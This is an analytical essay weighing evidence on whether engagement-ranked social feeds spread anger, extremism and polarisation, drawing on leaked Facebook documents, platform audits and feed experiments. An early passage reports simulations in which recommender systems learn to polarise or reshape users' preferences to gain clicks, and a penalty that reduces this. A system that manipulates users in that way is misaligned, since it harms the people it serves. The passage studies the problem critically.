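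A simulation tested whether a recommendation system would learn to polarise users to get more clicks. It had three news sources and five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking anything else. Showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own. The system made 30 recommendations to each user. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter finding out what they liked, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. Once this had polarised them, it went back to left-wing articles and got more clicks than it could have at the start. The system exploited its influence over every user except the centrist.

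The film's speakers worry about feeds that only confirm what people already think, but this system polarised users by showing them content from their opponents. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that effect on studies of real social media users, but they built it into the simulation and describe it as greatly simplified. The experiment therefore shows that a simple learning program will find such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

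Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a version closer to Harris's claim. Their simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, and predictable users were easier to engage. The researchers compared a short-sighted system with a far-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning. The far-sighted system scored higher for engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but it pushed users' preferences strongly toward a narrow range, while the short-sighted system shifted them much less. Judged by the users' original preferences, the far-sighted system's recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the short-sighted system's.

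They then penalised the far-sighted system for moving users away from their original preferences, or from the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. Its value, measured by users' original preferences, rose to 6.21, while its engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 per cent below the unpenalised version. The paper calls this loss slight, but it would be significant for a company that depends on advertising.

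Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation, that real settings may differ, and that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice. Facebook's 2018 formula, as reported, predicts reactions to a post and doesn't plan how to change the reader, so it is short-sighted in this sense. Both papers report that Facebook has worked with reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the concern isn't purely theoretical, but using the technique doesn't mean the software has learned to alter anyone's politics.

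### The 64 per cent slide

The most quoted figure about Facebook's recommendations comes from a 2016 presentation, which stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools" (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020, *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*). Most of these joins came through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation's named author, Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site.

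In the Wiblin interview, Harris misstates the figure as 64 per cent of the extremist groups people joined being due to recommendations. The figure on the slide is a percentage of joins, and a single popular group can account for thousands of them. He later dates the presentation to 2018. That date may come from a separate 2018 presentation in the same article, which included a warning to executives that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness".

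It is less clear how widely the figure applies. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness* (2020) treats it as a figure for German political groups, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention a country. Other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem also existed outside Germany, though the percentage there may have been different.

The slide also lacks a baseline. Of every 1,000 people who joined extremist groups, 640 did so through recommendations and 360 did not. If none of the 640 would have found a group unaided, the tools multiplied joins by about 2.8. If half of them would have, the factor falls to about 1.5. We would also need the figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64 per cent of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was promoting every kind of group equally and had failed to make an exception for extremists.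 That would be a serious failure, but a different one from building software that favours extremism.

Even so, this is much better evidence for step 2 than the film's interviews, because Facebook was measuring its own product and had no reason to make it look worse. The company declined to say how it had dealt with the problem, but said it had learned a lot since 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in February 2020 that Facebook tries not to recommend groups that break its rules or are polarising.

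The same article describes another way ranking by engagement can distort a feed. Someone who likes, shares or comments on 1,500 posts has far more influence on the system than someone who interacts with 15. Facebook's staff found that these hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average, and that some were active for as much as 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team responsible for News Feed quality, proposed reducing the influence of hyperactive accounts. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about the effect on publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80 per cent.

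Not everything that staff found was bad. Some groups, often ones devoted to hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively.

### What happened after the 2018 change

Facebook had two reasons for adopting MSI. Zuckerberg said publicly that it would improve people's well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking with friends. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports from internal documents that the company also drew up the metric in December 2017 because comments, likes and reshares were falling.

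The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, people considered posts from close connections more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy. However, many users told Facebook's researchers that summer that their feeds had got worse.

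Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his most divisive posts were doing best. He pointed to one about things white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. Political parties in Europe made similar complaints. According to a 2019 Facebook report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

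Facebook's data scientists agreed that there was a problem and traced it largely to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". Part of the ranking formula, called "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares, possibly strangers to the user, would comment on it or share it.

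This is the best evidence in the documents for step 3, that provocative material holds attention best. It also shows an effect that none of the four models includes. In the models, the system chooses from existing content, but politicians in Poland and Spain noticed what the system favoured and produced more of it. A feed can therefore make politics nastier even if no reader's preferences change.

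Publishers and parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, though. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and blaming the algorithm is a convenient excuse for a party that runs negative campaigns. The traffic figures also don't fit a simple account in which Facebook rewarded outrage, since the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46 per cent of its traffic while ABC News lost 12 per cent.

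In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook remove the downstream boost more widely. Facebook was already removing it for civic and health information, and early tests had shown less false content spreading. By her account he was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Her account is strong evidence about the company's priorities at the time. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimised system, and that a team at Facebook worked to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the change had made Facebook angrier.

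Facebook was slow to correct a known problem with the anger emoji. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that from 2017 the ranking valued every emoji reaction, including the angry face, at five times a like. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* adds that the company made a last-minute decision in 2019 to drop a proposal to cut the weight, then cut it to one and a half likes in 2020. That cut would barely change the scores in the worked example. The immigration post would still win by 1.34 to 0.48, because almost all of its score comes from comments.

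### The Haugen disclosures and the limits of leaks

Many of the ranking documents became public through Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook. Cadwalladr (2026) recounts in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* that Haugen photographed thousands of them one by one and gave them to Horwitz. Gizmodo published a set of the ranking papers and called them an "unfiltered, if fragmented" look at the company.

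The fragments are somewhat biased. Many of the memos were written by staff whose job was to find harm, and Haugen and then the journalists chose the ones they thought mattered. A memo may also record one employee's opinion, which colleagues disputed in documents that nobody copied. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, made this complaint about the 2020 article. The Jakarta Post quotes him as saying that the article used "a couple of isolated initiatives" the company had rejected and ignored its significant efforts. He had a point about at least some of the coverage. The Wall Street Journal had to correct its podcast *Facebook Officials Shut Down Attempts to Make it Less Divisive* (2020), which had wrongly described executives as taking no steps against polarisation.

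But Facebook holds all the documents and could have published the ones that gave a fuller picture. Selecting documents can also exaggerate how common a worry was among staff, but it can't change the number of points Facebook gave to a comment.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents that no whistleblower chose, although the lawyers on each side still decide which ones to show. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 over harm to young users, a lawyer questioned Zuckerberg about emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set goals of raising the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. He said the company had since changed its approach. The emails support the film's account of the years when most of its speakers worked in the industry, but they are weaker evidence about later feeds. Much of the other material from these trials concerns teenagers' health.

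### Feeds since 2020

Some changes since 2020 have gone against the film's argument. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. In the worked example, Facebook's change would lower the 30 points for a comment on the immigration post and leave the photograph's score unchanged.

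A larger change was the move from friends' posts to recommended video. TikTok built its main feed around short videos from people the user had never heard of, and Instagram, which Facebook owns, copied the format with Reels in August 2020. In 2025 the judge James Boasberg, ruling in an antitrust case against Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, found that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. Meta had a reason to emphasise such figures, since they helped it argue that it competed with TikTok and YouTube and was not a monopoly. Even so, the shift was a reversal for a company that in 2018 had called passive video bad for people.

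The models suggest why this might matter. When most posts came from friends, the list of candidates was fairly short, and a user who had seen them all might stop. Now the candidates include almost everything on the platform, so the system can search far more items for ones a particular person can't resist. Autoplay also gives the considered self, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, less chance to decide whether to continue. The effect on feedback loops is harder to predict. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a larger pool of items sped up the narrowing when the system had perfect information about the user's interests, but slowed it when the system had to estimate them by trial and error.

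Companies have also begun to use the technology behind language models for ranking. In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published code for a feed that uses a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model made by xAI. The network uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to estimate the probability of each possible action on a new post. The program then multiplies these probabilities by weights, which are negative for actions such as blocking or reporting, and adds up the results. Facebook's ranking in 2018 used the same final calculation, though X's predictions may be better.

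These changes strengthen step 2 of the film's argument, because feeds now depend more on software and less on whom a user follows, but they don't strengthen step 3. A feed ranked by viewing time may do best by showing cooking and football, whereas one ranked by comments benefits from showing arguments. The switch to video could therefore make social media harder to stop using but less political.

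## What recommendation systems promote: audits and sharing data

The film cites only one study for step 3, the claim that false, angry and extreme material holds attention best, and that study provides little evidence about recommendation systems. Better evidence comes from audits, in which researchers record what a system shows people and compare it with a baseline.

### "Six times faster"

Harris's figure for how much faster false news spreads comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), *The spread of true and false news online*. They took stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false and traced their spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. According to MIT News, Twitter supported the work and gave the team access to its full archive. The data cover about 126,000 cascades (a cascade is a tweet and all the retweets that descend from it), involving about three million people.

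True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, but very few stories reached that many. The top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and true ones rarely passed 1,000. The six-times figure therefore describes the speed of unusually successful stories, and Harris is wrong to treat it as a general "six-times advantage" for falsehood.

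False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, Digital Trends reports. Automated accounts spread both at the same rate, so they didn't cause the difference. infoDOCKET's *Fake News Travels Six Times Faster Than the Truth on Twitter* (2018) relays the conclusion that people favoured incorrect information.

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander re-examined the data by matching true and false stories that had reached the same number of people. Stanford News (2021) explains that the two stories in such a pair could not be told apart by how they spread. False news travels in the same way as true news but is more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

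A difference in infectiousness can produce a much larger difference in how far a story spreads. Suppose each post of a true story leads on average to 0.5 retweets. The average cascade then contains 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 posts. If a false story is 70 per cent more infectious, each post leads to 0.85 retweets, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 posts. That is more than three times as many, even if ranking software does not promote the false story.

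Twitter introduced its personalised ranking in 2016 (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*), so for roughly the first ten of the study's eleven years, people were retweeting from chronological feeds. The study's result may count against the retweet button, which makes it easy to pass on a rumour, but it can't show that engagement-based ranking favours lies.

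Newer sharing records have a different problem, which is that they don't show whether people retweeted a post because they liked it or because the system showed it to a lot of people, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* They tried to isolate the software's effect by rebuilding the ranking code that X published in 2023 and running it in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 American election. Replies made up 33 per cent of the engagement with tweets that linked to unreliable sources, compared with 46 per cent for reliable ones. The rest was mostly quick reactions such as likes and retweets. X's formula adds all of these together, so enough likes can make up for missing replies.

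In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. Requiring a minimum level of predicted replies before a tweet got its full boost worked better. But Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, and Facebook's experience with comments suggests that many are just arguments.

### How an audit works

Many audits use software-run test accounts, often called sock puppets. A program plays or likes chosen material and records what the platform recommends next. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used a program that opened a random video in YouTube's French news section, let autoplay choose four more, and saved the recommendations at each step. Researchers control everything such an account does, so they can change one thing at a time. But the program follows recommendations that a person might ignore,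 and its activity isn't guided by personal interests.

Browsing records, by contrast, capture what real people watch, including the few who watch a lot of extremist video. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) persuaded 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that logged the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. Such records can't show what the same people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

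Researchers can measure amplification by comparing the ranked and chronological feeds shown to the same user at the same time. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), a program saved the first 50 tweets from each feed twice a day. Both feeds reflect the accounts a user has chosen to follow, so the comparison largely removes the effect of that choice. But the comparison misses slower effects. If people learn to write angrier tweets because ranking promotes them, the chronological feed gets angrier too, and the difference between the feeds understates the effect of ranking.

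### Anger and hostility on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers mixed the first ten tweets from each of a user's two feeds and asked the user to rate every one.

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents.

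When the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). This result from real users resembles the split that Kleinberg and colleagues model between the impulsive and the considered self.

Giving people what they say they want wouldn't entirely solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform might do better because it would have more tweets to choose from. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

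A different method gave similar results the following year. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, rather than a script, to play one of 14 invented Americans and decide whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts divided their time between For You, X's ranked feed, and Following, its chronological one.

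| Type of post | Following (per 100 posts) | For You (per 100 posts) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9 | 5.4 | +39% |
| Polarising | 14.0 | 18.5 | +32% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9 | 18.4 | +23% |
| Political | 38.0 | 43.4 | +14% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5 | 6.1 | −6% (possibly chance) |

Here, a post is "toxic" if a standard program for detecting abusive language flagged it, and "polarising" if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict. The 39 per cent increase in toxic posts amounts to about three more in every 200, or roughly 560 more a year for someone who reads 100 posts a day.

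The averages hide a large difference between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. X amplified toxic posts by 80 per cent for the left-leaning accounts but not detectably for the right-leaning ones, and it amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both. This counts against Roger McNamee's claim in the film that "everyone in your news feed sounds just like you". His description fits the right-leaning accounts better, since they saw 17 per cent fewer left-leaning posts in the ranked feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), another audit from the same election, also gives his claim some support. It found that new accounts that followed a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets soon received plenty of like-minded recommendations. Evidently, a feed can tailor political content to its users and still show them opponents who annoy them.

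Morosini and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may not react as people do, that all their accounts were new, and that the weeks after a presidential election are unusual. For You also includes posts from strangers, so the figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone. But Milli and colleagues found a similar result with real people in a quieter month, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as an artefact of either method.

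Hostility and unreliable information may also reinforce each other. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) examines two sets of tweets from unreliable sources and finds that highly toxic tweets were amplified more than the baseline, by about 10 percentage points in one set and 15 in the other. This suggests that tweets from unreliable sources are amplified partly because they are hostile, whether or not they are false.

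### Extreme politics on Twitter and TikTok

Angry posts needn't be politically extreme, and the evidence that Twitter amplifies political extremes is much weaker. When the company introduced ranking, it left a random 1 per cent of users with the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, used this group as a baseline to measure the amplification of tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts, and this is by far the largest experiment of its kind.

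In six of the seven countries, ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada it raised the reach of the Conservatives' tweets by 167 per cent and that of the Liberals' by 43 per cent. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as the AfD in Germany and the National Rally in France, less than moderate parties in the same country. But among American news outlets, it amplified partisan sources somewhat more than centrist ones.

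The baseline group, users with chronological feeds, still saw what users with ranked feeds had retweeted, so the true effects are probably larger than the measured ones. The study predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the feeds X has used since, so its findings about extreme parties may no longer hold.

TikTok should be a good place to look for the film's "rabbit holes", since its main feed depends so little on whom a user follows. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes 68 accounts, run by language models, that showed an interest in subjects such as climate change and vaccines. TikTok quickly moved them toward popular, safe topics. On American politics, the accounts gradually drifted toward videos that took the opposite side, whereas earlier studies had found a push to the right. Current events may explain the change.

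*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching a large number of left-wing or right-wing election videos wasn't enough to meaningfully personalise a test account's feed by politics. Earlier research estimated that only 30 to 50 per cent of TikTok's feed serves a user's known interests, and the rest is new material. These audits suggest that watching a few political videos doesn't by itself fill a feed with them, but each audit involved only a few dozen accounts, and people who like and share such videos may get a different feed.

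### The dispute over YouTube

Researchers have argued longest about YouTube. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 330,925 videos on 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. It found that people who commented on milder channels, including those of the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of commentators on controversial subjects, often went on to comment on white-nationalist "alt-right" channels. It also examined two million recommendations and found that following them made some of the moves from milder channels towards the alt-right easy.

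The comments are good evidence that some people moved toward extremism, but they can't show that recommendations moved them. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that YouTube's recommendations did the opposite, favouring mainstream media over fringe channels. Theirs is probably the paper Harris dismissed because the researchers had browsed anonymously. His objection applies equally to the recommendations Ribeiro and colleagues collected, since both teams used accounts without a viewing history.

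Most early research blamed the recommendation software. *Systematic review* covers seven studies on pathways to extremist content, six of which implicated YouTube's recommendations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies showed only that a path existed, not how many users followed it.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, analysed the browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no tendency for viewers to move toward more extreme videos during a session. Most of this period came before YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019, but Harris could fairly reply that the records cover only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, a milder category than the far right, also grew over those years.

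Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) addressed the complaint about anonymous browsing in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* by using 100,000 test accounts. Each account watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds each and then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions. The videos hardly became more extreme. For the most right-wing accounts, their average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

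"Problematic" channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts encountered at least one such channel. These include white nationalists and QAnon followers, but also socialists and religious conservatives, so the 36 per cent figure overstates how many accounts encountered real extremism. A real viewer could also have ignored the recommendation.

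In a later experiment, Hosseinmardi's team combined test accounts with real histories. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), they chose 125 people from a large panel, 93 of whom watched far-right channels. The experiment had two stages:

1. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube would treat all four alike.
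2. One account then copied the person's next 60 choices, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person's viewing. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

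This is compatible with what Haroon and colleagues found, because the two teams used different baselines. A system can offer a far-right viewer more fringe channels than it did ten videos earlier and still offer fewer than that viewer would choose. The test of real histories comes closer to measuring what YouTube adds. But the person's choices already included clicks on recommendations, so some of what the test counts as preference may result from earlier suggestions. Both experiments tested YouTube as it was after 2019.

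### Flat Earth and Pizzagate

In the transcript from Scraps from the Loft, Guillaume Chaslot claims that YouTube recommended the flat-Earth theory "hundreds of millions of times". He doesn't say how he counted, over what period, or which videos he included. Only YouTube has a complete record, so an outsider would have to extrapolate from a sample.

Even an exact count would mean little without the total number of recommendations YouTube made. YouTube typically shows about 20 recommendations beside a video and has more than 2.6 billion users. If each user opened one video, YouTube would make about 52 billion recommendations, and 300 million would be 0.6 per cent of those. YouTube could have reached Chaslot's number by recommending flat-Earth videos heavily for a day or very rarely for years. The number also doesn't measure how many people watched the videos or were persuaded by them.

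Pizzagate was a false story that a child-abuse ring operated from a Washington pizzeria, and it led an armed man to enter the restaurant. The researcher Renée DiResta says in the film that Facebook recommended Pizzagate groups to people who had never searched for the term but had shown an interest in other conspiracy theories, such as the idea that aircraft trails are poison. This is a plausible way for a system to spread a new belief among people inclined to accept it, and it is consistent with Facebook's own finding about extremist groups. But the film doesn't say how many people joined through recommendations, or whether the gunman was one of them.

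In 2019, before the film came out, YouTube reduced recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, including videos like the flat-Earth ones. The company first claimed that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by 50 per cent, and later by 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had checked these claims against independent data on behaviour. The 70 per cent figure also leaves out recommendations to subscribers, and in the researchers' records, subscribers to extremist channels received 45 per cent of all recommendations to such channels.

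### Who watches extremist videos

In those records, which cover the second half of 2020, about 15 per cent of participants watched anything from an "alternative" channel, a category that includes Joe Rogan's, and 6 per cent watched anything from an extremist channel, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels.

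Viewers of extremist videos tended to hold hostile attitudes before the study began. The researchers had survey answers from 2018 for most participants, and their statistical model predicts 51 minutes of extremist video a week for someone with the highest possible score for hostility to women and about five seconds for someone with the lowest. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of views of these videos, and nearly half of all these views followed a visit to another website.

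Chen and colleagues also tested for "rabbit holes", which they defined as cases where a viewer follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in about one of every 10,000 video visits. Three per cent of participants did it at least once, and 1 per cent reached an extremist channel this way. But 41 per cent of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to other extremist videos.

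The records can't show how these viewers first found extremist channels. Someone who subscribed to one in 2020 may have discovered it through a recommendation in 2017. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes the same point about first exposure. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that the people most easily radicalised may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its system.

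If the sample is representative, the 0.6 per cent would be about 1.5 million American adults, though the estimate rests on only a handful of participants. An audience that size could supply recruits for a violent movement, and YouTube hosts the channels and recommends more of them to people who already watch. But step 5 of the film's argument depends on changes across billions of users. The amplified hostility on X is a more plausible cause of such changes because it reaches people who never looked for it, though the amplification adds a few hostile posts in every hundred.

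## Experiments that change people's feeds or take them offline

X's ranked feed contains more anger and hostility than its chronological one, but people could read it without changing their minds. Step 4 of the film's argument needs evidence that exposure changes what people believe and do. Comparing heavy users of social media with everyone else won't provide that evidence, because the two groups may have differed before they started using it. For example, the viewers of extremist videos whom Chen and colleagues tracked tended to hold hostile attitudes before the tracking began.

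Random assignment helps separate the effect of a feed from differences between the people who use it. Suppose heavy users of X rate the opposing party at 20 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and light users rate it at 30. This could mean that X makes people hostile or that hostile people are drawn to X. To find out, a researcher takes 2,000 heavy users and tosses a coin for each to decide who keeps their usual feed and who gets a different one. Because the toss doesn't depend on anyone's temper, age or party, the two groups start with nearly the same average rating. If their averages are three degrees apart a month later, the cause is either the feed or chance, and chance matters less as the groups get bigger. The method fails if different sorts of people drop out of the two groups, because those who remain are no longer comparable.

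Most of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side. A common measure is the gap between a person's thermometer ratings of the two parties. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert effects into standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th.

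### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American presidential election, Facebook let a team of academics work with its own researchers to run experiments on its users. The academics took no money for the work and had the final say on the analysis, and the company could not block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the normal ranking. About 40,000 people took part, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from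 moderate friends. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not differ significantly from those of the people with ranked feeds.

Fortune (2023) reports that volunteers with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, so some of them replaced one company's ranked recommendations with another's.

A second experiment tested the echo chamber idea, that people grow more extreme because they hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed half of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent, or from 143 to 92 posts on a typical day. The researchers found no measurable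 effect on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

This experiment was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight measures, so its null result is informative. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

People saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to comment on or share the ones they did see, which slightly counteracted the change. David Lazer, one of the academics, told Fortune that the software helps people act on inclinations they already have.

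Another experiment in the series removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This did not change political attitudes either, according to the summary in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess. The change had looked promising because Facebook's own data scientists had traced much of the trouble with the 2018 feed to reshares.

### The dispute over emergency measures

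Facebook changed its ranking while the experiments were running. After the vote on 3 November 2020, it used 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false stories about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with this altered feed without reporting the changes. Readers might credit Facebook's everyday ranking with protecting people from misinformation, when the emergency version did so.

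Bagchi and colleagues estimated from a separate Facebook dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after the election. The share stayed lower until March 2021, so the drop covered roughly the last seven weeks of the experiment.

The objection is serious, but it explains only part of the result. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. So for every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency measures had lowered that figure by 24 per cent for the whole three months, the everyday feed would have had 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. That is still fewer than 100. (The sum is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.)

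The null result on attitudes needs the same caution. Half of the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had deliberately calmed with emergency measures, and the everyday version might have done more harm. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is less affected. Both of its groups still had ranked feeds, so the measures presumably affected both and the comparison between them remains fair, although it was made on a calmer Facebook than usual.

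Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the ranking had changed partway through. Science, which had published the paper, printed a letter making this criticism and an editorial warning that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

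Bagchi and colleagues also worry more generally that a company could make its feed look better during a study. It could know about the study beforehand because academics register their plans in advance, and it wouldn't have to announce changes to its algorithm. They don't accuse Facebook of having done this.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Companies rarely agree to experiments like the ones in 2020, as *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. The paper is from CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University. Researchers therefore work without the companies' help, asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on screen.

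*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used such an extension on X in the summer of 2024. (*Science* published the study in 2025 under a new title.) A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

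The researchers ran two experiments side by side, with 1,256 people in total. For seven days, one experiment pushed hostile posts far down people's feeds and the other added extra ones. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are fairly uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The shifts were slightly larger when people answered questions in their feeds during the experiment, at 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 degrees colder.

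The two experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, which is still strong evidence. Participants also probably weren't tailoring their answers to please the researchers, since three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The study doesn't show how long the change lasts, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Anger and sadness shifted by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but that difference was gone by the final survey.

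### Switching X's algorithm on

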